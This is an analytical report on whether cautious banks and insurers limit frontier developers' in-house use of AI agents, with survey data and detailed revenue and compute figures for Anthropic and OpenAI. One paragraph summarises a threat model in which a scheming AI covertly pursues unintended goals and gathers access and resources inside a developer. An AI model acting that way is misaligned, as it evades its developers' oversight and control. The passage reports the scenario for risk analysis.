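# Whether cautious enterprise demand constrains frontier developers' own use of autonomous agents

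## What it would mean for buyers' caution to constrain developers

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general AI models. They sell access to those models and also use them in their own offices and research groups, increasingly as agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, for example to run code or operate a browser. Businesses buy agents too, but banks, insurers and other closely supervised firms often let an agent do far less than its developer lets it do in-house. It is an open question whether that caution limits developers' own use of agents, and whether it makes an AI catastrophe any less likely.

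The German insurer Allianz is one of these careful customers. In January 2026 it announced that it was building agents with Anthropic to handle insurance claims, from the first paperwork to processing in motor and health insurance. Allianz employees take over when a case is sensitive or very complex. In Project Nemo, an older and stricter Allianz system for simple claims after natural catastrophes, agents only recommend and a claims professional makes every decision to pay, according to *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. Meanwhile, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026 interactive agents inside Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee.

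The two companies differ in their agents' autonomy, meaning how much an agent does, and how consequential its actions are, before a person directs, checks or approves them. An agent that sends one bank transfer unprompted does much less than one that writes code all night for a reviewer to check, but its action is more consequential because it can't be undone. Anthropic has measured how much agents do by counting how often its own programmers intervene. Interventions per coding session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, but the count doesn't measure what was at stake in each session. Allianz's arrangement is an example of bounded AI, meaning AI restricted to approved tasks and actions, with records kept and a person approving important actions.

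Internal use is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. Researchers often write of "internal deployment", which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The paper distinguishes this from development, when the system does not yet do real work. Internal use is slightly wider because it also includes work with released models, such as when Anthropic's staff use the same model that Allianz buys.

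Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, temporarily or permanently. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting loss of human control. If an insurer cannot stop a claims agent for an afternoon, it has lost control of the agent, but the loss is not catastrophic.

### How far regulated buyers let agents act

A regulated buyer is an organisation, such as a bank, insurer, hospital or utility, whose regulators supervise its use of software. The most detailed recent figures come from British finance, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026. The Bank ran the survey jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms' conduct. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed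 questions on agents.

According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents, and the same share used agents to support human decisions. Some 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement.

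The firms restrict agents most in tasks that move money. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. But coding agents were among the most widely deployed. A bank can keep agents out of its payment system and still buy them for its programmers, and programming is a large part of what frontier developers use agents for. The results are self-reported, and the regulators present them as evidence only about the firms that took part.

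Reports from the following weeks also show financial firms limiting AI's autonomy. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times story relayed by the Chinese news portal Ifeng (凤凰网) in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Lyudvig (2026) reports in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production. A German study covered in IT Finanzmagazin's *Finanzinstitute setzen bei Agentic AI auf menschliche Kontrolle* (2026) found that human control of agents remains important to banks and insurers.

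Figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, seem to contradict the British survey. In June 2026 the Alliance put the share of financial firms with agents at 62%, and CIO Dive reports that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. Much of the gap probably comes from how autonomy is defined. An agent that acts within fixed rules falls short of "broad autonomy" in the British survey but would count under a looser definition. Definitions can't explain the whole gap, though. Even if no British firm had more than one of the three kinds of agent that act, those kinds would cover 70% of respondents, or about 88% of the firms with agents, which is still below 93%. The samples must therefore differ as well. The British figures are more useful here because they show which permissions firms grant and which they withhold.

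Personal liability is one reason for buyers' caution. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the regulator would apply its existing rules for senior managers to agents and hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, Reuters, in The Star, December 2025). That gives executives a reason to want a human to approve each consequential step.

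The restrictions may loosen. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. But it also doubts that full autonomy would suit current regulation or British public opinion. The law firm A&O Shearman singled out that passage as frank in its *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

Enterprise caution means buyers refusing, delaying or restricting agents because of liability, audit or safety concerns. A pilot that never expands is not necessarily evidence of it. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's worldwide survey for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 55% of industry respondents found the value of AI hard to measure, as did 76% of those at large institutions, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*.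 A bank that cannot show that a pilot pays for itself has reason not to expand it, even if it has no concerns about liability. A cheaper, better product would resolve the bank's doubts about value but might not reduce its caution.

### The chain from a purchase to a catastrophe

Suppose, then, that the caution is real. For it to lower catastrophic risk through the market, all of the following have to hold:

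1. Regulated buyers restrict agents when they buy or deploy them.
2. The restrictions cost the developer revenue, or change what buyers require of its products.
3. The developer responds by changing how it trains models or how it spends its budget.
4. That change alters the developer's internal use of agents.
5. The altered internal use alters the chance of a catastrophe.

The surveys support the claim that buyers restrict agents, at least in finance. The claim would be wrong if firms had written restrictions but mostly didn't enforce them. The British survey gives some sign of this, since 94% of full respondents had firm-wide AI policies or standards but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems. The claim would also stop being true if firms lifted their limits as they gained experience.

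Buyers' restrictions on agents may not reduce a developer's revenue. A developer that charges by the amount of processing earns roughly as much from a bank whose agents draft every decision for a human to approve as from one whose agents make the decisions themselves, because the model does much the same work in both cases. The developer loses revenue when buyers refuse or delay using agents, or limit them so tightly that they run fewer tasks.

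The other way a restriction can reach the developer is through changed requirements. For example, Allianz and Anthropic are jointly developing systems that log every decision with its rationale and data sources. But a developer can add logging in the software around a model without changing how it trains the model. Lost revenue may not constrain the developer either, because its budget stays the same if investors cover the shortfall or sales to less cautious customers make up for it.

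Even if a developer changes its models to satisfy cautious buyers, it can still run them differently in-house. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that often have fewer safeguards than the products on sale, including "helpful-only" versions built to comply with any request. Employees may be able to rewrite a system's standing instructions or connect it to other internal systems, and some systems may have permission to launch training runs. A developer could therefore sell a model that stops to ask for approval while its own researchers use a version that does not. Buyers' caution would be more likely to constrain the developer's own use if separate versions were expensive to maintain, or if models still stopped for approval after their settings were changed.

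Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that developers' internal use of AI matters to catastrophic risk. In one of their scenarios, a company unknowingly gives its research work to a scheming system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the system gathers access and resources. In another, a company whose AI speeds up its own research accumulates power that nobody outside can see or check. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likelier to come from criminals misusing released models will care less about internal use. Cutting internal use could also do little to reduce the risk if the developer cut the wrong agents, since a thousand agents that tidy documents probably matter less than one with permission to start a training run.

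Even if every step linking buyers' caution to developers' own use of agents holds, the overall effect may be very small, because it can shrink at each step. In an invented example, if caution cost a developer 10% of its revenue, and the company cut its computing by 5% in response but protected its research, computing for internal agents might fall by 1%. If the company gave priority for the remaining computing to the agents doing the most sensitive work, the effect on risk could be smaller still.

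### Market discipline and its limits

One natural expectation is that the market will discipline developers. A company that wants to sell to insurers has to build what insurers ask for, and once it has paid for logging and approval tools, it can use them on its own agents at little extra cost. It also has a reputation to protect, since a serious accident in its research division would alarm its customers' risk committees. Kwon and Casper offer some support for this view. They observe that companies often make meaningful improvements when problems with released systems become visible, and that customers' need for compatibility pushes suppliers towards stable versions. Regulators may add to the pressure. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026) sets out expectations for technology providers as well as financial firms, though its subject is agentic products for the financial sector.

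The other expectation is that customers cannot influence how a supplier uses its own technology. Kwon and Casper are more naturally read as supporting this one. They contrast the visible problems of released products with internal use, which produces no user reports or press coverage, so the mechanism that improves released products cannot operate. Stix and colleagues go further. They expect developers to run their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. They also think that developers may sell less to outsiders to keep a competitive advantage. A developer that did so would be giving up revenue by choice, so a customer's threat to withhold revenue would have much less influence on it.

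These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because buyers' discipline could work well on the product without affecting how the developer uses agents internally. Its reach depends on what conditions buyers attach to their purchases. Requiring a log of every claims decision concerns only the product, while requiring the supplier to monitor its own research agents would concern the company and bypass most of the chain above. British financial firms do not seem well placed to enforce the second kind of requirement. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, as reported by 凤凰网, only 24% said they deeply understood the third-party systems they use, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety.

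### Two senses of "constrain", and a test

"Constrain" is also ambiguous. The effect of buyers' caution might be a limit, meaning that a developer uses fewer internal agents or gives them less autonomy. Or it might be a safeguard, meaning that the developer keeps the same number of agents with the same autonomy but adds better protections, such as closer monitoring, narrower permissions or a reliable way to shut them down.

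Whether buyers' caution produces safeguards and whether it limits developers' use of agents are separate questions, and better safeguards can loosen the limits. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention is the bottleneck on what agents produce at Anthropic, and that employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents. If demand from banks funded much better tools of this kind, each employee could supervise more agents, and the developer would probably run more of them. The net effect on risk would depend on whether monitoring improved faster than the number of agents grew.

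Testing for either sense means comparing a developer's actual internal use of agents with what it would have been if regulated buyers had accepted agents as readily as other customers do, with everything else the same. Caution acts as a limit if the developer has fewer agents, or less autonomous ones, than it would have had. Caution acts as a safeguard if the agents the developer does have are better protected than they would have been.

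Rapid growth in developers' internal use of agents does not refute the claim that buyers' caution limits it, since growth might have been faster without that caution. Better safeguards do not show that buyers' caution led to them, because a new law or a bad incident could have produced them. Stronger evidence would be a developer changing its in-house permissions soon after signing a large regulated customer, or a consistent difference between developers that depend on such customers and those that do not. Internal documents that gave customers' concerns as the reason for a decision would be stronger still.

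Outsiders rarely see evidence of this kind. Anthropic agreed to give METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but still redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. METR was trying to establish how much AI is actually speeding up research at Anthropic, and it is harder to establish how fast that research would have gone if customers had been less cautious.

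Regular figures from developers would help. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how they divide their computing. The first and third measures would provide evidence about limits on internal use, and the second about safeguards. Anthropic adds that it would expect its own numbers to shift if there were coordination on the pace of frontier development. The company is in a position to know what would change its internal use, and it doesn't mention customers as a cause. But the post was not about customers, so this is only weak evidence that their caution doesn't constrain Anthropic.

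## Who pays frontier developers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish the share of its income that comes from regulated buyers, which determines how much revenue those buyers could withhold. The two companies' results do show roughly who pays them, which puts some limits on that amount.

### Anthropic

The most detailed accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October as it prepared to go public. Anthropic divides its revenue into usage-based revenue, from customers who pay for the amount of AI processing they consume, and subscription revenue, from customers who pay a fixed fee. In the first half of 2026, usage brought in $13.064 billion (about 80%) and subscriptions $3.222 billion (about 20%), according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark).

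A week later the company added its third quarter in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, puts revenue for the first nine months of the year at $26.3 billion from usage and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Subtracting the first half leaves about $13.2 billion and $3.7 billion for the third quarter, so the split between usage and subscriptions has barely changed.

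The 80% and 20% shares do not separate businesses from consumers. Subscriptions include the Team and Enterprise plans that organisations buy as well as the Pro and Max plans for individuals, and Anthropic does not report them separately. Usage-based revenue may include some individuals, since a lone programmer can also pay by consumption, although Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, attributes the whole $13.1 billion to enterprise customers. One customer can also contribute to both totals. The self-service Enterprise plan starts at $20 a month per employee, and the customer pays for usage on top. A bank that put 1,000 employees on it would pay $20,000 a month in fixed fees, presumably counted as subscriptions, and its programmers' usage would presumably count as usage-based revenue.

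The split implies that individuals' subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and possibly much less. That share is small but not zero, so *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) is wrong to say that Anthropic has no consumer business.

Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft. 极客公园 reports that this share rose from about 11% of revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. This route probably suits regulated buyers, because a bank that has already approved Amazon as a supplier can buy Anthropic's Claude models under that existing relationship.

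By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them had passed $1 million and about 250 had passed $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An earlier article, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026), describes the group as organisations and "prosumers", Anthropic's word for individuals who subscribe to AI tools for knowledge work. Few individuals can be spending $100,000 a year, though.

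These large customers paid $26.1 billion over the twelve months, or 74% of revenue, according to Sacra. About 40 million smaller customers paid the rest. The large customers therefore paid an average of about $2.2 million each, but the biggest paid far more. The top five accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none exceeded 10%. Their share fell to 21% in the third quarter, or about $3.6 billion.

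In this count, Anthropic must be treating the companies that buy through cloud providers as its customers, rather than the providers themselves. Three providers handle 48% of sales, so at least one would have to exceed 10% if the providers were counted.

A bank that paid Anthropic the average $2.2 million would supply less than 0.01% of its revenue, so a single bank has very little power over that revenue. Regulated buyers matter only as a group, but they can act alike without coordinating because many of them have the same supervisors and liability rules.

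Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports, and the company has been offering discounts to those who commit to minimum spending over several years. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the third quarter alone. Anthropic also tells investors that it organises its research priorities, product plans and sales teams around business use. If business customers cut back generally, it would hurt the company badly. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, June 2026) made this point about companies that were balking at the cost of AI, a different motive from caution but one that would reduce revenue in the same way.

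### OpenAI

OpenAI depends less on businesses. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50% from the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reports that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said enterprise revenue had doubled from the previous quarter, consumer revenue had grown 20%, and each now supplied about half of the total.

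Those statements fit together. If each half was about $5 billion, the second quarter must have brought in about $2.5 billion from enterprises and $4.2 billion from consumers, which matches the reported total of $6.7 billion. The enterprise share would then have risen from about 37% to 50% in three months. This is harder to reconcile with Friar's statement to shareholders in August that most of OpenAI's revenue already came from enterprise customers, as reported in IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). She may have been using a different period or a wider definition of enterprise. The November figures are the better guide because they cover a whole quarter and add up.

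Nearly all of OpenAI's consumer revenue comes from subscriptions. About 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay. Advertising had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, which is about $250 million a quarter, or 2.5% of third-quarter revenue. OpenAI sells businesses workplace plans and access to its API, which lets customers' own software call the model and is billed by usage. The reports on the third quarter don't give separate revenue figures for workplace plans and the API.

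Customers also cover less than half of OpenAI's operating costs. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, and Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company is still far from profitable. OpenAI has to cover the difference with money raised from investors. Its latest funding round, which values the company at $1.25 trillion, has so far brought in $11 billion, about enough to cover one more quarterly loss of that size.

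Investors do care about sales, however. That valuation is about 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion. If investors kept to the same multiple, losing $1 billion of yearly revenue would reduce the company's value by about $25 billion and make its next funding round harder to raise. Banks' caution could therefore affect OpenAI by lowering investors' expectations, even though banks' payments cover only a small part of its costs.

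### Google, Meta and xAI

AI customers matter even less to developers that belong to larger companies. Google can pay for its Gemini models from advertising and from its cloud business, which was growing strongly in October 2026 even as advertising growth slowed, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. It also profits from its competitors, since it sells its own AI chips to OpenAI and is both an investor in Anthropic and one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing. Google Cloud's customers include banks and hospitals, so their caution could reduce Google's sales, but Google has other ways to pay for its research.

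Meta has hardly any enterprise AI revenue to lose. It was only beginning to court corporate customers in October 2026 (Estrada, 2026, *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind*), and its money comes overwhelmingly from advertising on its social networks. If regulated buyers refused Meta's agents entirely, the company would miss a market it had hoped to enter, but it would not lose existing income.

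xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX and can draw on that company's other income and its access to lenders. In October SpaceX raised $40 billion from the investment firm Apollo to buy AI chips, and it rents out computing as well. Kahn lists it among the suppliers from which Anthropic has agreed to buy computing. Some of what a bank pays Anthropic may therefore end up helping a rival developer.

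### Why the revenue figures are hard to compare

Anthropic and OpenAI record cloud sales differently, so their third-quarter revenues of $17 billion and $10 billion are not directly comparable. When a customer buys $1 of processing through a cloud provider, Anthropic uses gross accounting, recording the whole dollar as revenue and the provider's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI uses net accounting for sales through Microsoft and records only its own share, about 20 cents, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. American accounting rules permit both methods.

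The cloud providers' cut of Anthropic's sales can't have exceeded $3.8 billion in the first half of 2026, because that was the company's entire spending on sales and marketing, which also includes advertising, staff and the computing that free users consume. Subtracting the cut would leave first-half revenue of at least $12.5 billion, or 77% of the reported figure. If the same proportion held in the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue after the cut would have been at least $13 billion. Anthropic would still be ahead of OpenAI, but by less than the reported figures suggest.

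The difference also affects how much money a developer loses when a cautious customer decides not to buy. If a hospital decides against spending $1 million on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic reports $1 million less revenue, but part of that money would have gone to Amazon.

### The missing figure for regulated buyers

None of these accounts of the two companies' results breaks down revenue by the customer's industry, so readers can't tell from them what banks, insurers, hospitals and utilities pay, let alone what they would pay if they were less cautious.

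Such a breakdown would be hard to make in any case. The accounting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Auditors are regulated and most management consultants are not, so it is unclear how much of Deloitte's spending should count. PwC, another accounting firm, builds Claude into the work it does for clients. If one of those clients is an insurer, Anthropic may record the revenue under PwC's name. Similarly, when a bank's programmers use another company's coding tool that runs on Claude, Anthropic may record the revenue under the tool maker's name.

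Figures on customer size give a loose upper limit on the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from regulated buyers. Customers who spend less than $100,000 a year supply 26% of revenue, and few of them are likely to be large banks or insurers. The five largest customers supply about another 25%. If those five are technology companies, regulated buyers can't account for much more than half of revenue. Their true share is probably well below that, because the remaining customers also include retailers, manufacturers and software firms.

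### How large the shortfall could be

A simple formula shows how much revenue a developer might be missing. Let R be its revenue in a quarter, r the share that comes from regulated buyers, and w the fraction of their potential spending that those buyers withhold out of caution. Regulated buyers now spend R × r. That is only the fraction 1 − w of what they would spend without caution, so their potential spending is R × r / (1 − w). The shortfall is the fraction w of that amount:

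shortfall = R × r × w / (1 − w)

For Anthropic's third quarter, R is about $17 billion. Assume that r is 25% and w is 50%. Regulated buyers would then be spending $4.25 billion when they could be spending $8.5 billion, and the shortfall would be $4.25 billion. Both percentages are assumptions chosen for illustration, and the result is sensitive to them. In billions of dollars, with R held at $17 billion:

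| Regulated share of revenue (r) | 10% withheld | 25% withheld | 50% withheld | 75% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.25 | 12.75 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 20.4 |

The shortfall rises in proportion to R and r. Anthropic's revenue has grown since the third quarter. In November the company reported a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $81 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). That is about $20 billion a quarter, which would raise the shortfall in the example to about $5.1 billion.

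The withheld fraction has a stronger effect. Raising it from 50% to 75% triples the shortfall, because the same observed spending then implies a much larger potential market. This also makes a low regulated share ambiguous. If banks supplied only 5% of Anthropic's revenue, they might have little use for its models, or they might want them badly but be holding back most of their spending. If regulated buyers bought nothing, the formula would give no answer.

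The British survey of financial firms did not measure spending, but it suggests that 50% may be too high for w. Firms that keep agents away from payments still buy them for coding, so the withheld fraction of spending is probably smaller than the number of restrictions suggests.

Caution may also delay spending without preventing it. If regulated buyers behaved exactly like Anthropic's other customers but one quarter later, they would be spending about 68% of their potential, because the company's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters. With r still at 25%, the shortfall would be $2 billion. A two-quarter delay would cost about $11 billion, because revenue grew more than threefold over that time. These losses depend on very fast growth. If revenue were rising 10% a quarter, a one-quarter delay would cost only about $0.4 billion.

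A shortfall of $4.25 billion is more than Anthropic's five largest customers paid in the third quarter, but less than its $5.4 billion revenue increase from the second quarter to the third. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts had lowered revenue by about $600 million between the same two quarters. With r at 25%, caution would lower revenue by as much as those price cuts if regulated buyers were withholding about an eighth of their potential spending.

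The same reasoning gives a smaller figure for OpenAI. If regulated buyers supplied 25% of its enterprise revenue, they would supply about an eighth of its total revenue, and withholding half of their potential spending would cost OpenAI $1.25 billion per quarter. That is about 11% of the operating loss that investors already cover.

Even these amounts may overstate what a developer loses. According to 极客公园, Anthropic says in its filing that demand has exceeded its available computing. While that lasts, some of the money that banks hold back is no loss to Anthropic, because other customers would use the computing instead. The shortage can't have been absolute, though. Anthropic could rent more computing at short notice, at a higher price, and a company turning away many customers would have had little reason to cut its prices unless competitors forced it to.

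## Whether lost sales would reduce computing for internal agents

Internal agents need the same kind of computing as customers do, so lost sales could increase or reduce the computing available to them. Chips that a developer has paid for but doesn't need for customers become available to its own researchers. But slower growth also leads investors and lenders to offer worse terms, so the developer can afford fewer chips in later years.

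### How Anthropic divides its computing

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in research and development. The $9.7 billion exceeds the whole computing bill, so it must include other costs. It is probably Anthropic's entire research and development expense. Subtracting the $2.4 billion from the computing bill leaves about $6.5 billion for research and development, and salaries could explain the other $3.2 billion. Personnel costs across the company were $1.857 billion in the second quarter alone, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

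On this reading, paying customers used about 27% of the computing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also puts their share at less than a third. Research used most of the rest, and free users of Claude used some of it.

The share of Anthropic's computing that goes to serving customers has been falling. Kahn reports that the cost of serving them rose 135% in a year, which implies that it was about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, or 44% of Anthropic's computing spending at the time. For 2025 as a whole, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on computing for customers and $4.1 billion on computing for research, a customer share of 40%. Revenue grew fourteenfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but most of the added computing went to uses other than serving customers.

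Anthropic's computing bill reached $9.863 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra. In the first half, the company spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, computing for customers would have cost $2.5 billion in the third quarter, leaving about $7.4 billion, mostly for research.

Only part of a developer's research computing runs internal agents. The rest goes to training and experiments, and Anthropic's published totals don't separate these uses. Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the finished models, take only a small fraction of developers' research computing. A developer could therefore lose a tenth of its research computing and still run more agents by postponing experiments.

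### What the missing revenue would have bought

Anthropic's accounts already reflect any sales it has lost because buyers are cautious. If regulated buyers are withholding $4.25 billion a quarter, as in the earlier example, the question is how much more research computing Anthropic would have had with that money.

The developer could not have spent all of the extra revenue on research. Serving the extra customers would have cost about $0.6 billion, and cloud providers could have kept up to $1 billion. That would have left $2.6 billion to $3.6 billion per quarter, or between a third and a half of estimated spending on research computing. By this measure, buyers' caution looks like a serious constraint.

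The shortfall looks much less serious beside Anthropic's reserves. At the end of September, the company had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion of available credit. The shortfall is 2% to 3% of the cash and investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still held $131 billion.

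With that much unspent money, Anthropic could have bought more computing for research if suppliers had offered it on acceptable terms. It did buy more in the third quarter. According to the amended filing, as quoted by Rijo, it bought $5 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. This suggests that the supply and price of chips limited Anthropic's research in 2026 more than its revenue did. However, not all of the unspent money is spare, because Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it holds.

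### Capacity that customers don't use

Kahn reports that Anthropic must pay for much of the cloud computing it has committed to, even if its customers use little of it. If regulated buyers spent $4.25 billion less than Anthropic had planned for, that would free only $0.6 billion worth of computing, the amount needed to serve them. Giving all of it to researchers would increase research computing by about 8%. The gain is small because the cost of computing is a small part of what customers pay.

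Even 8% is probably too high for 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the units of text in which developers measure usage, seemed to be growing much faster than supply, so other customers would probably buy much of the computing that banks didn't. Developers may also be unable to move computing on cloud providers' platforms to research, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes, and nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through those providers. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the computing behind its sales through cloud providers, so losing those sales would not have freed any computing for its researchers.

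A developer can also stop renting computing capacity. Short-term contracts made up about half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill, and the company could let them lapse. InterCapital reports that either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their $1.25 billion-a-month contract on 90 days' notice.

Customers' caution frees computing capacity only when the developer didn't expect it. A developer that expects banks to keep agents under tight limits will order fewer chips. Anthropic may be more exposed to surprises in future because it has signed contracts for many years of computing. By early November it had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion of that falls in the year after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before 2031, with nearly all the rest running to 2045. If the company signed those contracts expecting banks to loosen their limits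 and they don't, it will be paying for chips it can't use for customers. It could rent them to another developer, as SpaceX does with its own, or give them to its researchers.

### How much growth the commitments require

The commitments for the first year average $17.5 billion a quarter, compared with $9.9 billion spent on computing in the third quarter. Anthropic took in $1.72 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing that quarter. To keep that ratio, it would need average revenue of about $30 billion a quarter over the following year, so revenue would have to grow about 24% every quarter.

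Without caution, the company in the example would have started from revenue of $21.25 billion and needed to grow about 14% a quarter. So caution adds about ten percentage points to the growth Anthropic needs each quarter, a much heavier burden than the comparison with its cash suggests.

Recent growth has been close to the required rate. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, but Sacra's estimates of annualised revenue imply growth of only 23% over about three months, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. Anthropic writes in its filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". In *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) considers the company a real business with satisfied customers, but thinks the filing doesn't settle whether it can grow fast enough to pay for the computing it has promised to buy.

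Missing the target would not force cuts immediately. Suppose revenue stopped growing, other costs stayed the same and Anthropic bought only the computing it had already committed to. Its operations brought in about $2.7 billion of cash in the third quarter, the difference between Sacra's figure for nine months and Mowshowitz's for six. The larger computing bills would turn that inflow into an outflow of about $5 billion a quarter in the first year and more than $16 billion a quarter afterwards. If payments were spread evenly within each period, cash and investments would last until about the middle of 2029, even with no new money from investors. The revenue lost to customers' caution would have made them last six to nine months longer.

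This projection is crude because a company whose sales had stalled would start cutting spending long before its money ran out. But it shows that Anthropic could keep supplying its researchers with computing through a year or two of disappointing sales if it chose to.

### When capital becomes dearer

Over a longer period, sales affect how much computing Anthropic can add to what it has already ordered. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. In the example, revenue would be 25% higher without caution. If investors valued the company in proportion, the same number of shares would raise about $15 billion more, enough to pay for four and a half months of computing at the third-quarter rate.

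That is probably an upper estimate, because share prices depend on expected sales as well as current ones. If investors expect banks to buy in 2028 what they are declining to buy now, the banks' caution will lower the price only a little. The price would fall further if investors began to think the banks' limits were permanent.

Slower growth could also make it harder for developers to borrow. Under a deal announced in October, a new company financed by Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion arrangement if Anthropic defaults, according to Dina. Lenders evidently wanted protection against default even by a customer with so much cash, and they would presumably want more if its sales weakened. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing, already fell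 more than 30% in October as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with revenue, according to a Reuters report relayed by EconoTimes.

Epoch AI says Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand their computing faster than the rest of the world because their revenue and funding have both grown rapidly. That expansion would probably slow if revenue and funding both weakened.

### OpenAI's greater dependence on investors

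OpenAI's computing costs more than its customers pay. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to clawdbytes (2026), an online digest. That averages $12.5 billion a quarter, compared with third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. The testimony implies that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on computing in 2025, which is plausible. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked accounts that put total costs that year at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

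The equivalent shortfall for OpenAI was $1.25 billion a quarter, or a tenth of its average computing bill. The direct loss is modest, but it adds to the large amount OpenAI already needs from investors. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised its planned computing spending from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July and projected that it would burn through $278 billion of cash.

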